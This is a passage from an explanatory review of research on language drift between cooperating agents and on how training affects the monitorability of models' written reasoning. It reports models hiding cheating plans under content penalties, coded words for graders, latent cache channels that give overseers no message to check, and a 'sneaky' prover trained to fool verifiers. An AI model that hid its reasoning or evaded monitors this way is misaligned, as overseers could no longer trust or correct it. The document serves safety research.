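When only the German was rewarded, its score rose by 8.21 points and the English score fell by more than half. Training the second agent alone raised the German score by 6.07 points and left the English unchanged, so letting the first agent drift added only 2.14 points.

The rewards that kept the messages closer to English also raised the German score, to as much as 28.08. Lee and colleagues suggest that these rewards help by narrowing the range of codes the agents have to search. The added models may also have supplied useful information. The agents had learned English from talks, and a language model trained on captions could give them information about how captions are written. This fits the finding that language models trained on captions brought the English score back to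 about 25, while one trained on Wikipedia articles brought it to only 21.63. The experiment therefore shows that readable messages needn't reduce performance, but it leaves open whether constraining messages would help agents already trained on the domain.

### Why fluent English can lose the meaning

The reward for likely English added a second term:

R = log p(German caption | English message) + β · log q(English message),

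where q is the probability that a separate language model gives to the message, and β sets its weight. The French sentence doesn't appear in the second term, so only the first protects the meaning, and that depends on a second agent that can learn new meanings.

One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The agent trained on the German reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several times. Its partner still produced the German for an older man. With the reward for likely English, the message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is much easier to read but omits the jacket's colour, as does the German translation. The agent that also had to match the picture kept the black jacket.

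Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how often words in the human English version also appeared in the messages. The reward for likely English raised this share from 22% to 55% for "to", and from 57% to 72% for articles and similar words. Nouns rose only from 38% to 39% and verbs from 17% to 18%, while adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. A language model can predict the small grammatical words from their neighbours, so adding them is an easy way to make a message more likely. The nouns, verbs and adjectives convey most of the information specific to one picture.

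The picture reward also came from a separate model, which judged how well a message matched its image. This ties the message to something neither agent can change. With both rewards, the agents recovered 33% of adjectives and 26% of verbs, and Lee and colleagues no longer found swaps like "punk" for "child". With the picture reward alone, the English scored 14.20, presumably because a few jumbled content words are enough to identify a picture.

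Adding the picture reward to the fluency reward raised the English score by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Each score is an average of three runs, which varied by similar amounts, although a comparison of individual sentences from typical runs did find a significant difference. The picture reward also helps preserve only visible details. It can keep a black jacket described as black, but it would do little for a message about a deadline or about which test failed.

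### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways in which messages can drift from human language. Structural drift affects grammar and fluency, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, words no longer fit what they describe, as when "punk" is used for a child. In pragmatic drift, an agent's partner takes a message to mean something that a person wouldn't. They estimate pragmatic drift from the gap between the partner's success and that of human listeners.

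They used their game with cartoon scenes to compare several ways of combining human captions with a reward. In the table, fluency is the log probability of a message under a language model, so values closer to zero mean more fluent messages. The percentages show how often a listener picked the right picture from two similar ones.

| Speaker's training | Fluency | Training partner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
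| Captions only | −8.63 | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | −442.00 | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | −11.75 | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together, captions weighted 0.1 | −18.08 | 94% | 71% |
| Captions and reward together, captions weighted 1 | −10.68 | 90% | 69% |
| Frozen captioner, captions chosen by word scores | −10.18 | 92% | 81% |
| Frozen captioner, captions chosen by predicted listener | −10.02 | 83% | 86% |

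The speaker trained only to write captions never saw the second picture, so it couldn't adjust its message to tell the two apart. People still understood it better than any speaker whose captioning weights could change during reward training. Reward training after captioning lowered people's success from 78% to 62%.

The KL penalty restored most of the fluency but less than half of the lost human success. Training on captions and reward together gave a similar result. The partner's success rose to 90% or more, while people's stayed at around 70%. Each human score comes from 400 judgements, so differences of two or three points between these methods could easily be chance, but the gap of roughly 20 points between partner and people is far too large for that. In these runs, much of the agents' gain from the reward came from using language in ways that the partner understood but people did not.

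The most successful approach left the captioner's weights alone. For each picture, the frozen captioner produced 20 candidate captions, and a second component learned from the reward which one to send. In the best version, this component contained its own model of a listener and scored each caption s by

p(target | s) · p(s | target picture).

The speaker scores each sentence s by multiplying the predicted chance that a listener who reads s will pick the target by the probability that the captioner would write s for that picture. Suppose "Mike is wearing a hat" is true of both pictures and has a caption probability of 0.4. Its score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" fits only the target, it might score 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, and the speaker would send it. People picked the right picture 86% of the time with this speaker, and 87% of the time when a simple rule chose the most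 distinctive human-written caption.

Freezing the captioner didn't rule out semantic drift. The other version of this approach learned to score the words in a caption directly, without predicting how a listener would choose. It sent "the tent is in the tree" for a picture with a tent on the ground. A captioner makes mistakes, and a component that chooses among 20 of its captions can learn to prefer the mistakes that help its partner.

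The approach also limits the speaker to messages the captioner produces. This works for pictures because most of its captions describe the right scene, but Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a general language model, whose samples may have nothing to do with the task.

The benefit of a fixed listener also depended on the speaker. Human success rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with a KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% for the one that scored words directly. It barely changed, at 87%, for the speaker that already predicted how a listener would choose, and fell slightly for the one that combined captions and reward.

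### Returning to human language during training

A developer can also keep training the agents on human examples, rather than limiting what the reward can change. Lowe and colleagues describe negotiation agents that learned to imitate people and sounded human but bargained badly. Practising against each other made them much better negotiators, and their designers limited drift from human language by alternating this practice with further imitation. Lowe and colleagues call methods of this kind supervised self-play.

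Agents trained on human examples can still form private habits. When Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents this way on a picture game with 10,000 human examples, the agents did slightly better with their own partners than with others. Combining what a group of these agents had learned into a single new agent improved results on this game, probably because habits peculiar to one pair tend to average out.

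Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested supervised self-play on Lee's translation game and compared it with a method that needs no further human data. Their method repeats a short cycle:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher with its partner for 4,000 steps on the German reward.
3. Let the teacher translate a set of French captions into English.
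4. Train the student to imitate those translations for only 200 steps.
5. Let the partner adjust to the student for 300 steps, then start again.

The short imitation stage is meant to filter out the teacher's odd habits. The student quickly learns regular patterns, such as putting "a" before a noun, because they appear in many of the teacher's messages, but a habit that helps with only a few captions appears too rarely to be learned in 200 steps. In most cycles, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway through and continued with the reward alone, the English score immediately began to fall sharply.

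Before the game, the agents scored 29.39 on English and 15.68 on German. Training on the German reward alone lowered the English score to 14.50 and raised the German to 27.11. Seeded iterated learning kept the English at 29.40 and raised the German to 28.29. Supervised self-play came close, with 29.73 and 27.35, when it gave human examples and the reward equal weight. With a tenth of that weight on human examples, the English fell to 19.16, and with five times as much, the German reached only 24.64. Supervised self-play therefore depends on the weighting, but in this game equal weighting preserved the English without lowering the German score below what the reward alone achieved.

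Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, and it did worse than no penalty on both languages. They blame the form of the penalty. Minimising the KL divergence of the agent's messages P from a reference model Q is the same as maximising

H(P) + average of log Q(message),

where H(P) measures how random the messages are, so the penalty partly rewards randomness. Dropping that part improved both scores, but the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning. Their reference model had also learned only what captions look like in general and never saw the French. Like Lee's fluency reward, it could not favour a correct translation over an unrelated caption. A copy of the original translation agent would have been a better reference, so the result says little about KL penalties of the usual kind.

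Mixing human examples into the training corresponds to minimising the divergence in the other direction. Each English example is paired with its French source, so this constrains what the messages mean as well as how fluent they are.

Twenty-two people compared pairs of English messages. They clearly preferred messages from both seeded iterated learning and supervised self-play to those from training on the reward alone, but they didn't reliably prefer one method over the other. When they could see the French, they preferred the human caption to either method's message in nearly four out of five comparisons. Rare words remained a problem. To describe a man climbing a rock wall, the agent trained by seeded iterated learning wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Its messages also matched their pictures no better than before the game, so the imitation stage preserved meaning but didn't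 add any.

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) later reported a weakness in each remedy. Supervised self-play can collapse late in training, and agents trained with seeded iterated learning assign a lower probability to human text. The paper combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

These early agents were small recurrent networks, and some had learned English only from tens of thousands of picture captions. Modern language models probably start with a much stronger tendency to use words in their ordinary way, so the experiments are better evidence of how drift happens than of how quickly it would happen today.

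### Agents that exchange caches instead of words

A developer can also decide that agents shouldn't use words at all. When a language model reads text, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much later tokens draw from that token, and the value is the information they draw. These vectors form the model's cache, which holds much more detail than the text the model would write about what it read.

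Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, built a way for one language model to pass its cache to another. Both models read the same question. A trained network, the fuser, then combines the caches layer by layer:

new cache = C + F(C, S),

where C is the receiving model's own cache, S is the other model's cache and F is the fuser. The receiver writes its answer from the new cache. Both language models stay frozen, and training adjusts only the fuser so that the receiver gives the correct response a higher probability. This is the same kind of objective that trains picture connectors, with another model's cache in place of an image.

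Fu and colleagues compared fusing caches with sending ordinary text messages, in which the first model writes an analysis of the question for the second. For a pair of small Qwen models, accuracy averaged over four multiple-choice tests was 37.0% for the second model alone, 42.6% with text and 48.0% with the fused cache. When two other models supplied the cache, the advantage over text was 4.2 and 3.1 points. On one of the tests, the time per question fell from about 1.6 seconds with text to 0.45 seconds with the fused cache, because writing an 80-token message took 1.3 seconds and fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

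The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that text had been losing useful information. When Fu and colleagues replaced the first model with a copy of the receiver, which added no new knowledge, average accuracy was still 46.4%. About 9.5 of the 11 points gained over the receiver alone therefore didn't require a second source of knowledge. The fuser had also been trained on 500,000 examples, while the models that exchanged text had no extra training to communicate. The gain in speed is easier to interpret because it comes directly from not writing the message.

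If the first model sends its analysis as text, a person can read it and see whether it misled the second model, but with the fused cache they can read only the question and the final answer. Fu and colleagues mention cases in which the first model's misunderstanding leads the receiver to a wrong answer, and an overseer would have no message to check for the mistake. They list the absence of explicit text as a possible privacy benefit because it exposes less of the content to outsiders, but it also hides that content from an overseer.

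In a separate test, Fu and colleagues converted one model's cache for use by another and found that the result lay in the same region as the second model's own caches. That might make it easier to apply existing tools for reading the second model's activations. But Khashabi and colleagues built soft prompts that lay close to real words and had effects unrelated to those words, so similarity alone doesn't show how the cache affects the receiving model.

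In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had a team of agents reason and communicate with each other without words. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a problem in turn, all running the same model with different instructions. Each reasons in vectors for up to 80 steps, much as Coconut does. A fixed matrix, calculated from the model's existing weights, brings each vector closer to the form of an ordinary word vector before the model takes it back as input. The agent then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the solver writes text.

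This system, LatentMAS, requires no training. Zou and colleagues report that it was about four times as fast as the same team exchanging text and produced 71–84% fewer tokens. They highlight a 14.6% accuracy gain, which is relative to a single model working alone. Compared with the text-based team, accuracy improved by an average of 2.8% in this arrangement and 4.6% in another, in which three specialists report to a summariser.

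The advantage over text looks smaller in percentage points. It averages about 1.5 points over the 24 comparisons that Zou and colleagues tabulate for the first arrangement, with 18 gains, two ties and four losses. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 66.7% with LatentMAS and 63.3% with text, a difference of one problem, and LatentMAS took about a quarter of the time.

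On that competition, the solver still wrote around 10,000 tokens per problem, which a monitor could read as easily as before. But the monitor would not see the plan, the critic's objections or the refiner's changes. If the planner proposed a shortcut and the solver followed it, the solver's text might present the shortcut as an ordinary step.

This loss of readability comes from the design of LatentMAS, not from training pressure. LatentMAS removes the step where the model would choose words, but the same model, with the same weights, writes readable messages when its designers let it. Training agents together through such a channel could make their messages even harder to read. A fluency reward or a set of human examples would have no wording to correct, because the agents exchange a cache instead of text. In Lee's game, even the most badly drifted messages consisted of tokens that an English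 reader could inspect and a fluency reward could score.

Zou and colleagues describe a debug mode that converts an agent's vectors into readable text. They also found that the vectors occupy nearly the same region as those a text-based agent produces while answering the same medical questions, which suggests that they encode related content. But the translation may be incomplete. Zou and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how models represent concepts, that writing out everything a sequence of vectors could hold may take far more tokens than there are vectors, about 471 times as many for their largest model. Forty vectors could then require nearly 19,000 tokens. The agents may use only a small part of that capacity, but a one-paragraph translation can't show which part they use.

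## What do rewards for correct answers do to written reasoning?

Most reasoning models still write out their reasoning in words, but the training that makes them good at reasoning usually scores only the final answer. Researchers call this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a program can verify each answer.

### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure that produced R1-Zero. At each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 outputs for each, consisting of some reasoning and then an answer. A checker scored the answers. The algorithm, called GRPO, then compared each output's reward r with the rewards of the whole group of 16:

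A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct output and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in the correct outputs more probable and those in the wrong outputs less probable, with limits on the size of each update. If all 16 outputs are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

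A applies to the whole output, so a stray word gets the same push as the step that solved the problem. Suppose the word "marinade" appears by chance in four of the outputs. If one of these is correct and three are wrong, the same proportion as in the whole group, the pushes roughly cancel (1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0). If two are correct, the total is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.3, and the word becomes more common. Over many questions these chance effects should average out, but if the word tends to follow good reasoning, training keeps reinforcing it.

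R1-Zero's only other reward was a format reward for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, and neither reward scored the wording. Apart from the weak KL penalty, the reasoning stayed in human language only because pretraining had made such language likely and because it helped the model reach correct answers.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning to imitate, because its researchers suspected that human habits would limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also came to use words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often. "Wait" was almost absent early on but surged after step 8,000 of 10,400. Readers can easily follow this change, since "wait" tends to mark a point where the model goes back over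 its work.

Other changes made the reasoning harder to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace, which DeepSeek attributes to pretraining on both languages. The reward for a correct answer was the same whichever language the model used.

For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model to imitate thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's own traces, which DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward to the reward for correct answers:

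language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

If the target language is English, a 200-word trace with 30 Chinese words scores 0.85, which is 0.15 less than an all-English trace. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, mixing in that much Chinese increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the same readable examples. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, so learning from those examples had not been enough to prevent it. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, while performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. This loss in performance is small, but it was measured on a single small model and comes only from keeping the words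 in one language. The reward doesn't depend on what the words mean, so an English trace that just repeated "marinade" 200 times would receive the full reward.

### Odd words and lost meaning

Later reasoning models have produced stranger text. 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, gives examples from OpenAI's o3, including "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". The post considers several explanations, which have very different consequences for an overseer. The words may belong to a new and more efficient language, in which case the trace contains meaning that people can't read. They may instead be meaningless accidents that training has attached to good reasoning. They could also be filler that helps by pushing a stale line of reasoning further back in the text.

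1a3orn suggests testing this by deleting the words. Accuracy should fall a great deal if the model uses them as a language, and little or not at all if they are accidents. A small drop would be hard to interpret, though. The researcher Jozdien points out in a comment that a model may do slightly worse simply because the edited text no longer looks like what it normally writes.

Ordinary words used with new meanings can be a bigger problem for monitoring. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracked o3's vocabulary during reward training, before any safety training. Words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common and increasingly referred to whoever might be grading or overseeing the model, rather than to anything in the task. The researchers noticed this only by reading many traces by hand. They also observe that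 GPT-5 seems to use "Redwood", a research organisation's name, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. A monitor that searched for "grader" or "test" would miss these references, although a person who knew the convention could read them easily.

*The Unintelligibility Is Ours* concludes that models whose reasoning looks like a code are imitating people's hurried notes. The post examines DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. As the model works through a long puzzle about the order of events, it drops verbs and spaces, abbreviates names and occasionally inserts a Chinese word. This shorthand doesn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and the abbreviation "Dg" is two, and a 92-token passage of shorthand shrank to 89 tokens when the full words were restored. Another trace confused two Chinese characters that are both spelled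 "dao", an error people make when typing on phonetic keyboards. The resemblance to human notes makes the shorthand less alien, but other people's hurried notes can also be hard to read.

Safety training, rather than rewards for correct answers, may have caused the strangest examples. In the comments on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a researcher who worked on the o3 traces attributes the repeated strings almost entirely to safety training, which included fine-tuning on the reasoning itself. The researcher thinks reward training caused the subtler changes of meaning, and expects such changes by default. Another commenter replies that no other company's models write reasoning as strange as o3's, even though some of them probably went through more reward training. But those companies may have trained their models to write legibly without saying so. Comparing finished models can't settle the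 question unless the companies disclose more about their training.

Some evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that reward training can reinforce nonsense. Another comment on 1a3orn's post quotes *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The paper reports that gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer at first, but can increase later, when some outputs containing it happen to succeed. This was especially common on long software engineering tasks. We would expect this from the "marinade" example, since a single score for a very long output gives little indication of which words helped.

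### Monitorability during training

If odd wording hid the information that overseers need, monitorability should fall as training continues. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) measured monitorability at many points during training. They trained copies of two small models that could already write long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from R1. Training lasted 800 steps and used mathematics, code, science or instruction-following problems, or mixtures of these. Instruction-following problems ask for text that meets constraints a program can check, such as a length limit. The reward was the task score plus 0.1 times a format score.

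The monitorability tests used exam questions with misleading hints added. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option, and another looked like leaked code from the grading system. A separate language model read the reasoning and judged whether it openly credited the hint. The table shows changes in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

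| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains came without any reward for being easy to monitor, which is why the paper's title calls them a gift. But the calculation exaggerates the contrast between the two phases. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the later gain is measured from that early best. If training had no effect and the score only fluctuated between 0.35 and 0.45 around a starting value of 0.40, the table would show an early gain of 0.05 and no later gain. The largest early gains are probably too big to be noise, but the 0.06 gain for science and the 0.04 fall for mathematics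 are less certain. Separate results for Qwen3-4B do suggest that science training did some harm, since monitorability fell slightly on science questions and much more on code questions and tests of deliberate underperformance.

Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.639 after 600 steps on the other three kinds of problem and another 600 on instruction following, compared with 0.542 when trained without instruction-following data. The smaller model's peak rose from 0.420 to 0.566. Some of this improvement could come from the longer training, which also provides more chances to record a high score. For Qwen3-4B, mixing all four kinds of data from the start did almost as well, at 0.633.

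### Why the scores rose

Xiong and colleagues link the gains to two changes inside the models. The first is that reward training makes a model's output more predictable. They measure this by entropy, the average over tokens of

−Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.20. Versions of the models with lower entropy were usually easier to monitor, and the correlation was as strong as −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. The suggested explanation is that training narrows a model's reasoning to a few consistent patterns, which a monitor can follow more easily.

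The second change is in attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the more monitorable versions, both the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, but the answer, surprisingly, drew less on the reasoning. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model that draws more on it may be more likely to mention them. Its monitorability score could then rise even if its answers depended less on its reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

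They therefore tried a test without hints, changing the conclusion at the end of a piece of reasoning and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. On most tasks, versions of Qwen3-4B that scored well on this test also tended to score well with hints. This agreement, though less consistent in the smaller model, makes it less likely that the gains came only from attention to the prompt. But all of these results are correlations between versions of a model at different stages of training, and anything else that changes steadily over the same steps would also correlate with the scores.

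Task performance did not reliably predict monitorability. Most of the training runs made the models better at their tasks, but the correlation between performance and monitorability was positive in some subjects and negative in others, and the pattern differed between the two models. In mathematics, for example, it was positive for the smaller model and negative for Qwen3-4B. Training on instruction following alone made the smaller model easier to monitor but much worse at other tasks. In models trained on other data, skill at following instructions didn't predict monitorability.

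A likely reason is that g-mean² is calculated only from questions where the hint changed the model's behaviour. A model that gets better at chemistry may follow fewer hints, but that doesn't make it more likely to mention the ones it still follows. The reward depends on the answer, and mentioning a hint doesn't make the answer more correct.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps on easy, medium or hard mathematics. Its average monitorability was 0.39 after easy training, 0.36 after medium and 0.21 after hard. After hard training, it scored only 0.06 on mathematics questions. They suspect the model solved too few hard problems for training to settle on consistent patterns. In the GRPO formula, a question the model never solves has no effect.

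The models were also harder to monitor when the test questions were difficult. Solving a hard question requires a model to write out its reasoning, but a model that can't solve it may copy the hint instead, which takes very little reasoning.

### Reasoning that the answer does not need

The models in that study had learned to write long reasoning before the experiment began. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) started with models that had not, and their results are less encouraging. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku, and measured two properties of its reasoning.

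The first property, causal importance, is the extent to which the answer depends on the written text. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token k and recorded p(k), the probability that the model then gave to its eventual answer. With T tokens of reasoning in total,

causal importance = average over k of JS(p(k), p(T)),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before writing anything, and still gives it 0.9 at the end, scores about zero. It had effectively settled on the answer in advance.

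The second property, sufficiency, is whether the text makes sense without the question. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model, GPT-4o mini, to work out the answer, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same result. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass without including every step.

Reward training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 puzzles and sufficiency on 17. On some of them, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. For instance, when asked to transform a grid of numbers, the model listed the required operations without showing any intermediate grids.

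Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer immediately, without any reasoning. On puzzles where both properties had ended up low, immediate answers did about as well, and were 5 points more accurate on average. On the other puzzles, the model that wrote reasoning did 18 points better. So the reasoning lost its content mainly where the model could answer well without it. This is the bypass problem in a single model. When the model can compute the answer within a forward pass, the text's coverage can fall even while every word remains plain English.

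The model's reasoning tended to be clear after training on the same puzzles where it had been clear before. For eight puzzles where sufficiency and causal importance had both been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first had the model imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini. After reward training, sufficiency was below 0.1 without this preparation, about 0.45–0.5 with two to eight examples, and about 0.75 with 512. Causal importance rose from roughly 0.05 to 0.4 with 64 examples or more. Accuracy rose from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. Good examples evidently showed the model a way to solve the puzzles in writing, which the reward could then reinforce.

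Rewards for correct answers seem to strengthen whatever way of reasoning already works, which helps to reconcile the two studies. Xiong and colleagues started with models that already tended to explain themselves, and the models mostly kept doing so. The model Yu and colleagues started with often had no useful written method for the puzzle, and reward training frequently failed to produce one.

### Two frontier training runs

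Companies train their leading models for far longer than either study could. Guan and colleagues followed two such runs at OpenAI, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose considerably at the beginning of both runs and then stayed mostly level, apart from a marked dip midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely matched changes in the length of the reasoning. o3's monitorability scores fell on two sets of exam questions with hints, probably because the model had started writing less about those questions.

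Xiong and colleagues also found that average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29 when they raised the limit on output length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. This seems to conflict with the link between length and monitorability, but they varied how much a model was allowed to write during training, whereas Guan and colleagues tracked how much it actually wrote when tested. A higher limit during training may encourage rambling, while a very short output at test time gives a monitor little to read.

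The frontier runs count against the simplest version of the prediction, that written reasoning becomes steadily less readable as outcome reward increases. They are weaker evidence about whether people can still read it, because the monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it may share quirks of language with the models it monitored, so it might correctly interpret "watchers" where a person would not. o3's average monitorability held up during reward training even as its vocabulary shifted, so a stable score does not mean that the language has stayed the same.

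OpenAI stresses that it has results from only two runs, and that much more reward training could still reduce monitorability. Its later model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, but its architecture had also changed. Guan and colleagues warn that limited space for reasoning could favour compression, even without an explicit length penalty, and that random drift could slowly change the language. Neither effect would necessarily appear in the first few hundred steps, when Xiong and colleagues saw most of their gains.

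## What happens when the written reasoning is itself rewarded or penalised?

A reward for correct answers affects the wording of a reasoning trace only through the answer. Many developers also score the text itself, because long reasoning is expensive, mixed languages are hard to follow, or some thoughts would look bad to customers and regulators. A model can satisfy some of these rewards while still writing out all the reasoning it needs. Others conflict with the task reward, and these are the most likely to make a trace misleading.

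### Paying for shorter text

A length penalty applies regardless of which words the model drops. The model can still reason openly if the steps it needs are short enough, but when multiplying 17 × 24, it might write 340 (17 × 20) and the answer, 408, and leave out 68 (17 × 4).

Anwar and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, using graduate-level science questions. In an early version of their experiment, the median trace shrank from 886 tokens to 256, while accuracy stayed at about 45%. On a scale from 0 to 1, legibility barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.96, but coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.74, so the remaining text was about as clear as before but left out more of the reasoning. The text shrank by 71% and coverage by only 17%, so much of what the penalty removed was presumably padding.

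The loss also spread to subjects outside the training data. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a combined score for legibility and coverage, with a maximum of 4. After a later run of length training, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics, which the length training had not included.

### Style, format and valid steps

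Style and format rewards depend on how the reasoning looks, such as whether it appears between two markers or, in DeepSeek's case, in one language. Almost any argument can meet such a requirement, so the model can keep reasoning openly.

Before training Qwen3 to imitate long reasoning traces, its developers removed those that showed guesswork, incomprehensible text or a mismatch between reasoning and answer. This should improve the examples, but a trace could still pass the filter if it relied on a guess without showing it. A model trained on the remaining traces may therefore learn both to guess less and to leave its guesses out of its written reasoning.

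Process supervision rewards steps that a scorer considers valid, which encourages open reasoning provided the scorer can recognise a good step. But some ways of combining the scores also reward leaving steps out. If the scorer gives each step a probability of being valid and the reward is the product of these, three steps at 0.95 give 0.86 and two give 0.90, so the model gets a higher reward by skipping a step even when every step is sound. Averaging the probabilities would remove this incentive, but it still wouldn't penalise an omission.

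### Writing for a weaker reader

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the reader part of the training in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They worked at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems, and their method repeated a cycle:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. Reward a much stronger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
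3. Also train the prover in a "sneaky" role, with a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. Retrain the verifier on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones.

The sneaky role is meant to stop the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality. Over successive cycles, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate.

People with limited time then checked the solutions. They made nearly twice as many mistakes on solutions from a model trained heavily on correctness alone as on less optimised solutions. As prover-verifier training went on, they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so solutions that fooled a small model tended to fool people too.

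Training for both correctness and checkability improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method also needs problems with known answers. It teaches a model to make its solutions easy to check, but not necessarily to reveal how it found them, so an overseer could still miss that the model used a leaked answer key.

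Later researchers asked the reader to predict the model's behaviour instead. In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding traces from which a monitor drew the right conclusion. Anwar and colleagues describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, and suggest that a yes-or-no signal gives the model little indication of how its reasoning should change.

### Penalising forbidden content

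A content penalty lowers a model's reward for writing certain things in its reasoning, such as a plan to cheat on a test. If honest work is rewarded at least as much as cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by working honestly and reasoning about it openly. If cheating is rewarded more, the task reward conflicts with the penalty, because the model loses some of its reward when it writes down the plan to cheat. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that such penalties can remove signs of misbehaviour from the written reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour.

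A length penalty leaves visible gaps in the reasoning trace, but after a content penalty the trace may look complete. If a monitor then flags nothing, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Pressure nobody aimed at the reasoning

A developer can avoid all of these rewards and still change the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examines training in which the scorer sees only the final output, and finds two ways this can happen. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Second, the reasoning influences the output that follows it. If safe-looking reasoning makes a safe output more likely, the reward reinforces both, much as it reinforced every word of a successful output in DeepSeek's training. The paper offers a mitigation for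 each problem, and together they improved both monitorability and task performance over ordinary training.

A new model often starts by imitating reasoning traces from an older one, and can inherit whatever the older one had learned to leave out. Ordinary documents can also affect what a model writes in its reasoning. In *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation*, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) trained a customer-support model on invented documents about a monitor that looked for signs of concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and the training involved no reward, but the model's reasoning became less open about its concealment of product defects.

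### What open-weight developers disclose

*Open-weight training practices and implications for CoT monitorability* reviews what six developers published about models from 2025. Most of the developers applied some training pressure to the written reasoning, and several left out the most important detail, whether a reward model could read that reasoning.

| Model | Known pressure on the reasoning | Left unclear |
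|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Imitation of filtered traces; reward for one language; a harmlessness reward model that reads the reasoning | Whether a judge used for filtering read it |
| Qwen3 | Imitation of filtered traces | Whether later preference training scored it |
| GLM-4.5 | Imitation of three separately trained expert models | What rewards each expert's reasoning faced |
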